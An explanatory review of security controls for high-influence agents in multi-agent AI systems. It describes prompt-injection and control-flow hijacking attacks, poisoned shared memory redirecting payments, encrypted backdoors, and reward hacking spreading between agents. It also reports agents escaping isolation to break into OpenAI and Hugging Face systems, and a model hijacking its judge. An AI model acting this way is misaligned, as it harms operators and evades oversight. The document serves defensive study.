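# Security controls for high-influence agents in multi-agent AI systems: sandboxing, information-flow control and sharding

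## What makes one agent in a system more dangerous than the others?

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and continue. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank's payment interface. The model only produces text. The software turns parts of that text into tool calls, runs them and feeds the results back to the model as text. Many agents also have a memory, usually files or database entries that the software loads into the model's input in later sessions.

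Companies now connect several agents to work on one task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. Some of these agents can do far more damage than others if they go wrong. An agent is high-influence if compromising it would change the system's actions or outcomes much more than compromising a typical agent would. Its blast radius is the set of resources and agents it could then harm, directly or through other agents. Security controls for high-influence agents are meant to identify them and shrink their blast radius.

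A system's topology is the pattern of links through which its agents can communicate. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no links among themselves. The central agent is usually an orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. A tree has several layers of orchestrators above the worker agents, and in a full mesh every agent can send messages to every other. Six agents need five links in a star and fifteen in a full mesh. In any topology, several agents may also read and write a shared memory, such as a notes file or the history of a group chat.

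### Origins of the question

The name "multi-agent security" dates from a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that counted security among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They proposed monitoring whole networks as well as single systems, including "the centrality of AI nodes", and suggested that simulations could help defenders focus their monitoring on the most critical nodes and connections. They mentioned these ideas only briefly, as research directions, and gave no method. By November 2025, *MAS-Shield*, a defence framework, used centrality scores to choose which agents to audit.

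Schroeder de Witt released the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* in May 2025 to establish the field as a discipline. The much longer 2026 version, written with many co-authors, argues that security in these systems does not compose, so agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. It also recommends that defenders describe an attacker by two properties that older threat models lack, its position in the graph of agents and its "influence radius", or how widely its actions spread through interactions between agents.

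### A purchasing department

A small invented system makes the differences between agents easier to see. A company runs its purchasing department with six agents in a star:

- The orchestrator receives requests from staff, assigns the work and collects the results.
- The mail reader reads messages from suppliers and extracts what matters.
- The ledger agent keeps the accounts and reports which invoices are open.
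- The drafter writes purchase orders and letters.
- The payment agent can send money from the company's bank account.
- The checker compares each proposed payment with the records and approves or rejects it.

The department also keeps a shared file of supplier notes, with contacts, delivery terms and bank details. The mail reader adds to this file, and all the other agents can read it.

### Four sources of influence

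The orchestrator owes most of its influence to its position. Every message between the five workers goes through the orchestrator, which can alter it, withhold it or invent it. The workers have no other channel for comparing what they heard. In a full mesh, no agent has this power. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent's position can also change after the system is designed, because AI systems may come to prefer partners that are fast, cheap or always available, and so give them a more central role than anyone intended.

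An agent's authority depends on its permissions. The payment agent sits at the edge of the star and passes no messages between other agents, but it is the only one that can move money. The power to approve actions is also a form of authority, which Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls gatekeeping. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to grant someone else access, which a conventional permissions review can miss. The checker is a gatekeeper because it cannot pay anyone itself but, if compromised, could approve whatever the payment agent proposes.

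An agent has credibility when others act on its output without verifying it. If the ledger agent reports an invoice as unpaid, no other agent recomputes the accounts. This deference often comes from the software and has little to do with the quality of the model. *When Child Inherits* (2026) found that when one agent starts another, the new agent could inherit its parent's memory without restriction. Its exploits against a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, also worked with models from five other vendors. A child agent can therefore start with its parent's errors in memory, and switching to another company's model does not fix this.

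The fourth source is shared dependence, where many agents read one output or rely on the same memory, tool server or model. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AutoGen, a framework in which agents can share a group-chat history. An attacker who corrupts that history reaches every agent that reads it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, adds that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. Hammond and colleagues describe the few large models behind most agents as critical nodes in the wider network, since agents built on the same model share its weaknesses and may fail together. Some of these dependencies are also outside the operator's control. According to Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic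 AI*, a single deployed agent may combine a base model, an orchestration framework, plugins, memory and sub-agents from various contributors.

An orchestrator usually combines several of these sources, so in most discussions it is the first agent considered dangerous. The mail reader can also be dangerous because it can write to a file that every other agent reads, even though it has only one link, no authority over money and a clerical job.

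### Three routes to compromise

An agent's influence determines how much harm follows when it is compromised. An agent is compromised whenever it acts against its operator's intentions.

An outsider can hijack an honest agent, most often by prompt injection. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data separately. They can't do the same for a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

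The NCSC therefore prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into misusing its authority. For example, someone with no access to a company's bank account could email a payment agent that has access and get it to use the account for them. The NCSC does not expect a complete fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of these attacks, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

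Injected text can outlast the conversation in which it arrived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac that let a malicious document or website place instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

An agent may also be malicious from the start, because its maker is hostile or someone tampered with its model. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work on encrypted backdoors, which stay inactive until triggered and which standard analysis tools cannot detect. Testing before deployment offers little protection against such backdoors.

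Finally, an agent can misbehave without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned how prompt injections manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to hijack the judge in 4% of cases when its instructions said the judge was another language model, and never when they said the judge was human. Nobody had asked for the attack, but the training documents had introduced the idea to the model, so the 4% doesn't show how often ordinary models would do this. In a far more serious case in 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation, with some safeguards reduced, escaped their isolation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

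The cause of an agent's misbehaviour matters much more for repair than for containment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that tighter user access helps against outside attackers, while misbehaviour learned in training may call for redesigned rewards. For containment, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and says the system around it should block a forbidden action whether it results from manipulation, error or misaligned goals.

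### How a false note reaches the payment agent

The oldest defense against untrusted components is least privilege, a principle from the 1970s that every user or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The purchasing department follows this principle, since its mail-reading agent cannot make payments, its payment agent cannot read mail, and neither can edit the ledger.

Suppose an attacker plants text in an email that hijacks the mail reader, which then replaces a regular supplier's account number in the shared notes with the attacker's. Two weeks later, the supplier sends a real invoice for goods the company ordered. The ledger agent confirms that it is unpaid, and the orchestrator assigns the payment. The payment agent looks up the supplier's account in the notes and prepares a transfer. The checker compares the amount with the purchase order and the account number with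 the notes, finds that both match, and approves the transfer, which sends the money to the attacker.

The mail reader never sent the payment agent a message, and a log of the orchestrator's traffic would contain a routine payment order. Five of the six agents did their jobs correctly. The checker missed the problem because it relied on the same file as the agent it was checking. A false statement in the email, with no injected instruction, might have produced the same entry.

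Parisel's argument against relying on least privilege alone fits this case closely. Each permission looks innocuous on its own, but permissions combine when one agent can write what another reads. Together, the mail reader's right to edit the notes and the payment agent's right to pay let a stranger use email to control where the money went. Parisel's remedy begins with an influence graph, a directed graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can affect what the second does. The department's influence graph has an arrow from the mail reader to the payment agent, even though they send each other no messages.

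Experiments have produced longer versions of this path. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another and could exchange information only through the files their users shared. The experimenters planted adversarial content in one file. An assistant that read the file could store the content in memory and later reproduce it in a new file, which another user's assistant would then read. In the larger simulations, the content reached 60–80% of the assistants through chains of up to eight hand-offs, even when the assistants ran on the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna.

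Those figures depend on the main experiments' generous assumption that the assistants could send their files to an outside service run by the attacker, which put a fresh copy of the planted content into each file. Without that service, the content degraded at every hand-off as assistants summarised it or dropped parts. The workflows were also synthetic, and the attack had been tuned to each model. But the task was much harder than the one in the purchasing department, where a false account number only has to pass through one file once and doesn't need to copy itself.

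The agent that writes the note doesn't have to be the victim of an attack, either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Das and colleagues with agents whose instructions gave them misaligned goals. Those agents could record the goals in stored state for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the dedicated memory was switched off, some of them used shared files instead.

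### What the controls limit

Four kinds of control address different parts of this problem. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, networks, credentials and processes an agent can touch. It could keep a hijacked mail reader out of the payment system, but the reader's false note would still get through, because writing notes is its job. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness, carries the labels along as agents copy and combine the data, and blocks forbidden movements, such as an account number from an outside email ending up in a transfer. Autonomy limits restrict what an agent can do unsupervised, through spending caps, rate limits and approval gates. An approval gate could hold the first payment to any new account until a person confirms it. Sharding divides one agent's data, permissions or decisions among several agents so that no single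 agent can cause serious harm alone. For example, the department might let one agent propose a change of bank details and require a second to confirm it from a source other than the notes.

Each of these works best as a mandatory control, a rule that the system enforces outside the agent and that the agent cannot waive or change. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) explains that an agent that an attacker can manipulate is a poor safeguard against its own leaks. A $10,000 limit written in the payment agent's prompt works only as long as the agent follows its prompt, while a cap at the bank's interface still holds if the agent is hijacked.

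## How much more harm does a compromised hub do?

A hijacked orchestrator ought to do more damage than a hijacked mail reader. A clean test would be to compromise the agents in one system one at a time, with everything else fixed, and compare the damage. Most of the experiments below instead start an attack at an ordinary agent and record whether it reaches a powerful one. This tests how much of a hub's influence an attacker can get without attacking the hub directly.

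### Stubborn agents in a population of ten thousand

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, varied agents' network position directly. Their agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Repeated meetings usually bring everyone to the same word, even though nothing rewards agreement across the whole population. The researchers then added "committed" behavior to some agents, which always gave the other word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the established word in at least half of 200 runs.

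The agents ran on tables recording how four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) respond to every possible memory, because querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much. The tables closely reproduce the live models' behaviour. Each population had 10,000 agents, and the researchers tested eleven word pairs in both directions.

In the most uneven network, half the agents had four or five links and a few hubs had up to 100. The median critical fraction there was 2.6% when the committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they took the least-connected positions. In a more even network, the corresponding figures were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. In every condition, placing committed agents at the hubs required the fewest of them, or tied for the fewest.

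Even 2.6% of this population is 260 agents acting together, so we can infer little from the result about a single hijacked hub. In this result, one hub was worth about six randomly chosen agents, apparently because hubs took part in more meetings. In the main simulations, each meeting came from a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links met others ten times as often as an agent with five. The best-connected 2.5% averaged about 55 links, against 8.6 for the population, which gave them roughly 16% of the places in all meetings. A random 16% of agents also fills 16% of the places, and the least-connected 35% fills the same share to within a percentage point. On this rough arithmetic, the committed agents needed the same share of places in meetings however well connected they were.

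The choice of model mattered more than placement. These are the median critical fractions for randomly placed agents. The "preferred" word is the one a model's population tends to settle on when every agent can meet every other.

| Model | Word to overturn | Four links each | Nearly even | With hubs | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
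| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |

The threshold share of committed agents in the network with hubs ranged from 0.1% to 37%, depending on the model and the word. For three word pairs, committed agents had to make up 98% of the population to displace QwQ-32B's preferred word, even when they occupied the hubs first. No topology was safest for every model. Sparse networks were easier to tip for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but Llama's preferred words were hardest to dislodge in those networks.

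The main limitation is the task, because agents in the naming game hold no permissions and use no tools, and a hub's only advantage is that it speaks more often than its neighbours. An orchestrator can also withhold messages, alter them and decide which agent works next, so the sixfold advantage doesn't apply to the purchasing department.

### Reaching the centre from the edge

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) showed that an outsider could steer an orchestrator through its workers. Workers send the orchestrator results and status reports, such as errors and progress updates, and it uses the status reports to decide which agent acts next. The attackers planted false status information in a web page or file. The worker that read it passed it on as its own report, and the orchestrator responded by calling an agent that could run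 code. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking.

In tests of three popular frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings, a malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Older prompt injections almost never did. Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the harmful program, the file-reading agent then wrote one with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent ran it.

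A false report led to an action because the orchestrator could choose which agent ran next. But the researchers also attacked teams whose agents took turns in a fixed order instead of being chosen by an orchestrator, and those teams were vulnerable too. The researchers never compromised an orchestrator directly, so the study doesn't show how much worse that would have been. The same group has since worked on defences against control-flow hijacking.

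An attack can also fail to spread through a team. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tried two existing attacks on single agents running three different models, and the attacks succeeded 37–77% of the time. Against the multi-agent frameworks Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, the same attacks never succeeded. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tests defined success differently. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a team succeeded only if the team carried out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In the case the researchers traced, the pop-up did fool the browsing agent, but the instruction went no further.

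They then built an attack that used knowledge of which agents pass work to which. It entered through an agent that read web pages or files and targeted one that had permission to change files and run commands but took no input from outside the team. They tested it on the same three frameworks wired as a star, tree, chain, ring and mesh, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as the models and 50 runs per configuration. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%. A version that ignored the wiring and sent its content everywhere typically caused harmless diversions 14–24% of the time and harmful actions no more than 8% of the time, so knowing the topology helped the attackers a great deal.

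Averaged over frameworks and models, the harmful version succeeded in these proportions of runs:

| Topology | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Star | 61% |
| Tree | 57% |
| Ring | 53% |
| Chain | 49% |
| Mesh | 48% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the high figures for stars and trees to hubs that relay an instruction with little loss, whereas longer or redundant routes give agents more chances to reword or filter it. The 13-point gap between star and mesh is modest, and smaller than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62%) and GPT-4o (46%). Distance also predicted influence poorly in the mesh, where a six-step route worked better than the three-step shortest path because the content reached the target's neighbours from several directions.

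Keeping the connections between agents secret offered little protection. Using only the system's public interface, the researchers identified the agents and links with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. They also attacked two working applications, GPT-Researcher with eight agents and TradingAgents with twelve, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios when allowed up to ten attempts at each. In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the system converted its input into tables of numbers, which left almost no room for an instruction.

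The researchers also built a prototype defence that scores how far each agent can be trusted and restricts the risky ones. In a preliminary test on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, it cut the average attack success rate to about 5%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Every attack also started at the edge, so the star's higher figure measures how well a hub relays an attack, and a compromised hub could do more harm.

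### A weak worker under a strong orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a star similar to the purchasing department's. An orchestrator had two workers, one that queried a staff database and one that sent emails. Only the orchestrator had information about both. The database had a public table and a private one holding social security numbers, and access controls blocked the private table unless a privileged user was logged in. The attacker could plant text only in the public table, and had to wait until a privileged user's ordinary question led the database agent to read it. An attack counted as successful only if the social security numbers arrived at the attacker's email address.

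The researchers ran five models 3,000 times each. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once every 4–9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9–20 and GPT-4.1 once every 17–56. The ranges cover three database sizes and attackers who did or didn't know the database's structure. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked about once in 500 queries in one setting and never in the others, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked. Even at one leak per 500 queries, the paper estimates that a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days.

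The most useful result for the question of hubs comes from mixing the most resistant model with the most vulnerable one:

| Orchestrator | Workers | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4–9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6–16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two settings, no leaks in the other four |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

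Naik and colleagues found that upgrading the orchestrator barely reduced leaks, while upgrading the workers nearly stopped them. The weaker database agent paraphrased the planted instruction when it reported back, so the request no longer looked malicious by the time it reached the stronger orchestrator.

The attack still depended on the orchestrator, because the database agent could get the stolen data out only if the orchestrator told the email agent to send it. The experiment also upgraded both workers together, including the one that first read the hostile text, and it shows that a team's resistance depended mostly on that agent. An orchestrator already under an attacker's control could have requested the numbers itself whenever a privileged user was logged in.

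A variant of the experiment removed the email agent, and the attacker instead tried to get private data copied into the public table. A GPT-4.1 database agent did this once every 167–250 queries when working alone and once every 42–63 with an orchestrator above it. Claude Sonnet 4 never did it alone, but did so once every 78–500 queries with an orchestrator. Adding an orchestrator made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. All of these tests used one kind of database and no defences beyond access control.

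### One compromised agent among four

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that starts with an agent that is already hostile, so it doesn't test how an attacker gets in. It used teams of four agents for finance, healthcare, law, education and news, and ran them on ten models. In the test most relevant here, one agent had instructions to return false, contradictory or useless output. An attack succeeded if it produced a misleading result or made the task fail.

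A single such agent succeeded in 20–70% of cases across models and three AutoGen arrangements. The average was 44% with a central orchestrator and 47% both when agents took turns in a fixed order and when each agent chose its successor, so one bad agent in four is a serious problem in all three arrangements. But the main results don't separate the agents by role, so they can't show whether compromising the most central agent did more harm than compromising another. Success was also easy to achieve, because a worker can make a task fail just by not doing its part. A language model judged these cases, and it agreed with human labels less often for this attack (80%) than for prompt injection (100%).

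Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a hostile agent that relied on persuasive language alone. It failed for every model, subject and arrangement. But when a user's request falsely claimed the backing of someone in authority, the teams carried out the harmful action in up to 82% of cases, averaged across models in the most susceptible arrangement. The two tests also differ in source, since the false claim came with the user's request and the persuasion came from a fellow agent. Still, they suggest that an agent's credibility depends less on how well it argues than on what the system tells others about it.

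### The label on an agent

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues) tested that idea in September 2026 on much newer models. An orchestrator had four workers, one of which had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to choose a worker to do it. It could see a label for each worker, for instance whether the worker's model belonged to the same family as its own. In some tasks the label was false. The study ran 1,890 tasks with eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three agent frameworks, for 27,826 valid runs.

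Reversing the workers' family labels had a large effect on whose advice reached the orchestrator and a smaller one on the outcome. The orchestrator received risky advice from the risky worker in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The risky response determined what was done in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

When another worker disputed the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 100% across systems. Asking all four workers cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but reduced the further spread of the risk by only five percentage points. It mattered more when the orchestrator changed course. With all four workers consulted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

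Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. Certifying that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three frameworks, probably because a certified label is more convincing but doesn't show whether the worker's advice is sound. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. Requiring a check before action improved most measures in two frameworks but worsened most in the third, where the software seldom delivered a safer answer to the orchestrator.

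The size of the label effect is uncertain. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models used for the workers changed along with the label, so some of the difference may come from the models. The scoring adds uncertainty too, because a language model scored the runs and agreed well, but not perfectly, with experts on a sample of 96.

### Cheating between neighbours

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) tested whether misbehaviour spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so an agent that did this was cheating. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

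In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file showing what each teammate had submitted and whether it had passed. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the file was still empty and they had nobody to imitate. The cause was a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

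Agents also imitated each other. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The network result shows that a direct link to a cheat makes a large difference. A cheat with 50 neighbours exposes ten times as many agents as one with five, but comparing exposed and unexposed agents doesn't test whether the effect is the same at every link. The shared sentence is stronger evidence, but about a different source of influence. A person or orchestrator that writes the instructions all the agents read can change the whole team's behaviour without anyone intending harm.

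Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Redwood Research quotes one OpenAI agent's reasoning during the Hugging Face attack. The agent recognised that the exploit was outside its task but noted "peers doing it" and continued. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against reading too much into this. The agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit.

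### Which kinds of influence have experimental support

The most direct evidence that an agent's position matters comes from the naming game, where each hub had as much influence as several ordinary agents because it took part in more interactions. The evidence is more limited for working teams of agents with tools. Attacks spread somewhat better through star networks than through mesh networks, but the choice of model made at least as much difference.

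On credibility, the reversed labels are good evidence that an orchestrator can favour a worker for reasons unrelated to the worker's advice. Vaid's experiments and the simulated office assistants that passed planted content to one another through shared files both support shared dependence. Several of these studies include authority in their design but hardly test its effect. The attack in OMNI-LEAK could work only while a privileged user was logged in, and Liang and colleagues always targeted the agent that could run commands. Neither study varied the same compromised agent's permissions and measured how the damage changed.

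The clearest case of a peripheral agent that rivalled the hub is the database worker in OMNI-LEAK, which remained vulnerable even with a much stronger orchestrator. The web and file readers in the other attacks came close, since their reports were enough to make powerful agents act. All of these agents read material from outsiders and passed a version of it to other agents in the system, as the mail reader does in the purchasing department. A company that hardened only its orchestrator would still be exposed to attacks through such agents.

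## Which agents look influential from the system's wiring and permissions?

The configuration of a multi-agent system lists which agents can message each other, which tools they can call and which files they can read or write. A defender can use it to score each agent's influence without running or attacking the system. The scores depend heavily on what the defender counts as a link, and a poor choice makes the purchasing department's mail reader look harmless.

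### Degree, betweenness and reachability

Network science treats agents as points in a graph and the channels between them as links. The simplest score is degree, the number of links an agent has. Dividing by the largest possible number makes systems of different sizes comparable, so in a system of n agents:

degree(v) = number of links of v / (n − 1)

The orchestrator has links to all five workers, which gives it a degree of 5/5 = 1. Each worker has one link and a degree of 1/5 = 0.2.

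Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between other agents that pass through a given agent. For each ordered pair of other agents s and t, let σ(s, t) be the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) the number of those that pass through v. Then:

betweenness(v) = Σ [σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)] / [(n − 1)(n − 2)]

The five workers form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The only shortest path between each pair runs through the orchestrator, so its betweenness is 20/20 = 1. No shortest path runs through a worker, so each worker has a betweenness of 0.

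Directed reachability follows the arrows of a graph. An agent u reaches v if some sequence of arrows leads from u to v:

reach(u) = {v : u → … → v}

Messages in the star travel both ways, so every agent can reach all the others. Reach is more informative when the defender deletes an agent and checks which of the remaining agents can still reach each other. Without the orchestrator, no worker can send a message to any other.

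*MAS-Shield* adds up each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness scores. Closeness is high when an agent is few steps from the others. It then audits a fixed share of the agents, starting with the highest-scoring. With the usual definition of closeness, the orchestrator scores 3 and all five workers score about 0.76, even though one worker can move money and another only drafts letters.

There is good evidence that an agent's position in a star network affects its influence. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed an attacker at different points in networks of six agents, using models from six families. After ten rounds, the attack succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 24% from one of its outer agents and 33% in a full mesh. The order was the same for every model family, though success rates varied widely between families. The comparison changed the attacker's position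 but not its permissions, so it supports centrality as a measure of how well an agent can spread messages.

Researchers disagree about whether a high degree (many connections) should raise a risk score. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks channels instead of agents, and lowers a channel's score when the agents at its ends are well connected. An agent with many sources can compare them, so one corrupted message is less likely to decide the outcome. The ranking combines six structural features with two measured by ablation, which here means removing channels or blanking their messages. In customer-service tests, the top-ranked 10% of channels covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random 10%.

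The two positions are compatible. A well-connected agent can do more harm when compromised and still be harder to fool through any single channel, because it can compare sources. But the comparison only helps if the sources are independent. In the purchasing fraud described earlier, the payment agent and the checker relied on the same notes.

### Adding the shared notes

The mail reader writes the supplier notes and every other agent can read them. A graph of possible influence therefore needs an arrow from the mail reader to each of the other five agents. One of these, to the orchestrator, was already there because the two exchange messages. The other four are new:

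| Agent | Outgoing arrows, messages only | Outgoing arrows with notes | Betweenness, messages only | Betweenness with notes | Workers reached without the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | n/a |
| Mail reader | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Each other worker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The orchestrator's betweenness falls to 16/20 because the mail reader can now reach the other four workers without it. The mail reader's own betweenness stays at zero because it starts paths but is never in the middle of one. A defender who included the file and then ranked agents by betweenness would therefore still overlook the mail reader. Counting outgoing arrows or deleting the orchestrator would reveal the change.

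In the purchasing fraud, the false account number went from the mail reader to the payment agent through the file. The message graph connected the two agents only through the orchestrator, so a defender relying on it could reasonably conclude that a filter there would stop anything the mail reader sent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that how fast a compromise travels depends on routing rules and shared memory as well as the network's structure.

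Even the corrected graph gives every arrow the same weight, so an arrow to the drafter counts as much as an arrow to the payment agent. The graph also doesn't show what either agent is allowed to do.

### A theory of least autonomy

Parisel's theory combines wiring with permissions. It first arranges everything the agents can act on into a tree. The root is the whole enterprise, the branches are divisions and departments, and the leaves are individual resources such as a signing key. An action is an operation on one resource, such as reading or writing it.

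Parisel then defines a distance between any two actions, called the compositional blast radius. This is narrower than the usual meaning of blast radius, because it measures how far apart two permissions lie in the organisation and not how much damage they allow. It depends on the lowest branch that contains both resources. If that branch is D levels below the root:

distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1)

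Two resources that share only the root of the tree have a base distance of 1/2. The base distance is 1/8 if they share a top-level branch and 1/32 if they also share a branch one level further down. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. The sensitivity factor multiplies the base distance by between 1 and 2, depending on the more sensitive of the two resources. Because each level of the tree changes the base distance by a factor of four, sensitivity can reorder pairs within a level but can't give a pair inside one department a greater distance than a pair that spans the company.

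The next step is to identify which agents meet. One agent meets another if it can write to a resource that the other can read. Two agents also meet if they can exchange messages. Parisel counts this in both directions even when tasks flow only one way, because a reply can carry an injected instruction back.

Each meeting connects two agents' powers, and its influence potential measures how far apart those powers are. For a shared resource, the potential is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For direct messages, it is the largest distance between any action of one agent and any action of the other.

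The company chooses a threshold and draws an arrow wherever the influence potential is at least that high. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that can be done by the agents it reaches along the arrows. The system passes if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a fixed budget.
- The company has explicitly authorised every arrow.
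- No two agents form a pattern that Parisel calls collusion, although it requires no intent. In two of the patterns, one agent can approve access for another and either of them can influence the other. In the third, influence links areas that company policy keeps separate.

Parisel's worked example has ten agents in a company whose top-level branches are Operations and Corporate. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations. The relevant sensitivity factor is 1.75, so the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which Parisel uses as the threshold. The distance between an action in Operations and one in Corporate is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The autonomy budget is 0.5, so an agent can combine Finance with Engineering but not Operations with Corporate.

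These six agents illustrate the possible outcomes. "Span" means the largest distance between two actions:

| What the agent can do | Span of its own actions | Span of its effective autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write audit evidence, read legal holds | 0.875 | 0.875 | Over budget, with no arrows |
| Write a rate feed and a queue read by an agent with access to a signing key | 0.055 | 0.219 | Within budget, one authorised arrow |
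| Write settlement notes, a corporate audit package and a queue read in Engineering | 0.875 | 0.875 | Over budget, one authorised arrow |
| Write wire transfers and approve another agent's access to a release manifest | 0.055 | 0.219 | Within budget, but it influences the agent whose access it approves |
| Write a risk report and the evidence for its own release request | 0.055 | 0.219 | Within budget, but it influences the agent that decides its request |
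| Read a compliance bulletin | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The agent in the first row shares no resources and exchanges no messages with the others, so its degree and betweenness are zero and it cannot reach any other agent. A ranking by centrality would put it last, but it still fails because its two permissions span 0.875, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The release requester's permissions, by contrast, all lie within Finance, but it supplies the evidence that another agent uses to decide whether to grant the requester access.

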